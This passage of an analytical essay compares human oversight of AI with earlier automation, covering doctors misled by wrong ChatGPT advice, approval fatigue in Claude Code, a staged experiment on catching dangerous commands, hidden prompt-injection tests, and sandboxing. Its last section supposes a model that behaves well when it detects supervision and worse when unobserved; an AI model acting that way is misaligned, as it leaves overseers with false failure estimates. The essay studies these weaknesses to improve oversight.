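None of these studies measured how well doctors catch the software's mistakes. To do that, researchers would have to identify growths that the software missed while it was on, then count how many the doctors found anyway. Testing doctors with the software off may overestimate how many they would find, because a doctor who knows the software is off has more reason to look carefully.

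### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested how doctors respond to wrong advice. Researchers recruited the doctors between June and August 2025. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

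The doctors who received wrong advice scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 73.3% for them and 84.9% for the others, and reports that three of the six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong advice lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the other three.

Training had evidently not made these doctors reliable checkers. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial couldn't measure whether it helped. No group worked without AI, so the trial also couldn't test whether the doctors given bad advice would have done better alone. Errors in half the cases should have been easier to suspect than the rare errors of a reliable system.

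### Approving an agent's actions

The AI coding agent Claude Code originally asked programmers for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users turned off the agent's requests for approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

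Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so the comparison doesn't show that the same people changed.

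For its August announcement, Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous actions. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and did not tell them what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the firm recorded the answer. They also ran the same commands through the automated check. The published counts give this breakdown:

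| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

The testers would have added little as a backstop to the automated check. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, they caught six, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's, so people apparently tended to miss the same commands as the software. Using both protections would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

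The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run longer. But the gap between 14% and 89% is large, and the experiment staged failures without telling people which behaviour mattered, which is the right way to test a human backstop.

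Other evidence in the announcement is weaker. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve even more. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose which mode to work in, and the flagged sessions are not a random sample.

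### Whether less approval weakens oversight

On this evidence, a user who stops approving every command gives up a check that was catching few dangerous commands. Replacing it with an automated check that catches most of them is probably an improvement. Removing it without a replacement would be worse, and many users had come close to doing that, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

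In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who may not have reviewed anything for hours, becomes the backstop in a session that is already going badly.

Anthropic opposes laws requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants the rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but the experiment with the testers supports its objection to mandatory approvals. The interruption data can't show whether users monitor agents effectively. Researchers could test this by staging dangerous actions in sessions where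 the agent runs without approvals and recording how many users notice and stop the agent in time.

The best form of oversight also depends on whether people can undo a mistake. Programmers can often correct an agent's coding errors because they can test and review code before release, but nobody can recall an email that has reached a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that used Claude, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible. If software could identify those reliably, people would need to approve about one action in 125. They would have more time for each and would be less likely to reach the 50th request in a session. But Claude made the classifications, often without seeing the wider system, so the true share could be different.

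Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflected preferences rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans.

### How far the parallel holds

A model's record of good behaviour under supervision reflects both the model and the supervision, just as the Therac-20's record reflected both the machine and its interlocks. Users who approve each action see everything the agent proposes, but they can still miss dangerous commands. Someone who catches 13.6% of them will notice only about one in seven. If they decide to stop checking because they have rarely noticed a dangerous command, they will be relying on a large underestimate of how often the agent proposes one.

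People may also carry their trust from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code's turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic thinks growing trust may be part of the reason. But an old model's record is only indirect evidence of a new model's failure rate, much as the Therac-6's record was for the Therac-25.

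Better models also give their reviewers less practice at correcting them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The model's improvement probably explains most of that fall. The evidence that less practice reduces reviewers' skill is still thin, since the colonoscopy studies disagree. The evidence that reviewers lose attention is stronger, because the paid testers got worse within a single session.

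In other respects AI is easier to check than the earlier machines. A developer can switch off the backstop in a test and see what the model does, with no patient or passenger at risk. Trajectory Labs, an outside company working for Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that Claude models would read while working. None of 720 attacks succeeded with the automated check on, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with it off. Nobody could have known from the first result alone that it was mostly due to the models themselves.

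Testing in bulk also lets developers measure very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one task in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure. The clinic in Marietta would have needed many years to give that many treatments with its Therac-25, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once. The tasks must still resemble real use and differ enough from each other. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and ten attempts at one scenario provide less evidence than ten different scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the absence of any successes only rules out a success rate above about 4%.

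Copies of an AI system also have a disadvantage, because a flaw in one is present in all of them, while doctors don't all make the same mistake. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that an unsupervised medical AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

Automated checks don't get bored, and they can review every action. Their main weakness as a backstop is that they may share the model's blind spots, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared some of their failures. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which researchers had chosen. It will miss a larger share of Claude's real mistakes if it misjudges commands for the same reasons Claude does. Developers could estimate that share by collecting harmful actions that the agent attempted on its own and counting how many the check allows.

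Some protections don't depend on a person or program judging an action correctly. A sandbox isolates an agent's tools so that the agent cannot reach anything outside, which makes it the closest equivalent to a hardware interlock. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but notes that each new capability needs its own configuration. An agent also can't be fully isolated from the internet or a company's live systems if its job requires access to them.

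### When supervision changes behaviour

The Therac-25 behaved the same whether or not a physicist was standing beside it. An AI model responds to the text it receives, which may contain signs that someone is checking its work, such as an obviously artificial task. Training could therefore unintentionally produce a model that behaves well when those signs are present and worse when they are absent.

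Suppose such a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks when it appears to be supervised and once in 1,000 when it does not. A million supervised tests would produce about ten failures, so a careful analyst would estimate a failure rate near one in 100,000. Without supervision, the model would fail 100 times as often. A log of every intervention would be enough to estimate an ordinary machine's failure rate, but it would not reveal this difference because all the entries would come from supervised work.

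More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The developer would need evidence from work in which the model has no sign that anyone is checking, which it could get, for example, by reviewing a random sample of ordinary tasks afterwards. Planted test items would help only if the model could not distinguish them from real work.

Employers already have this problem with people. The safety driver in Uber's Tempe crash had a clean disciplinary record, but random reviews of the video from her car would have shown whether she watched the road when she thought nobody was checking.
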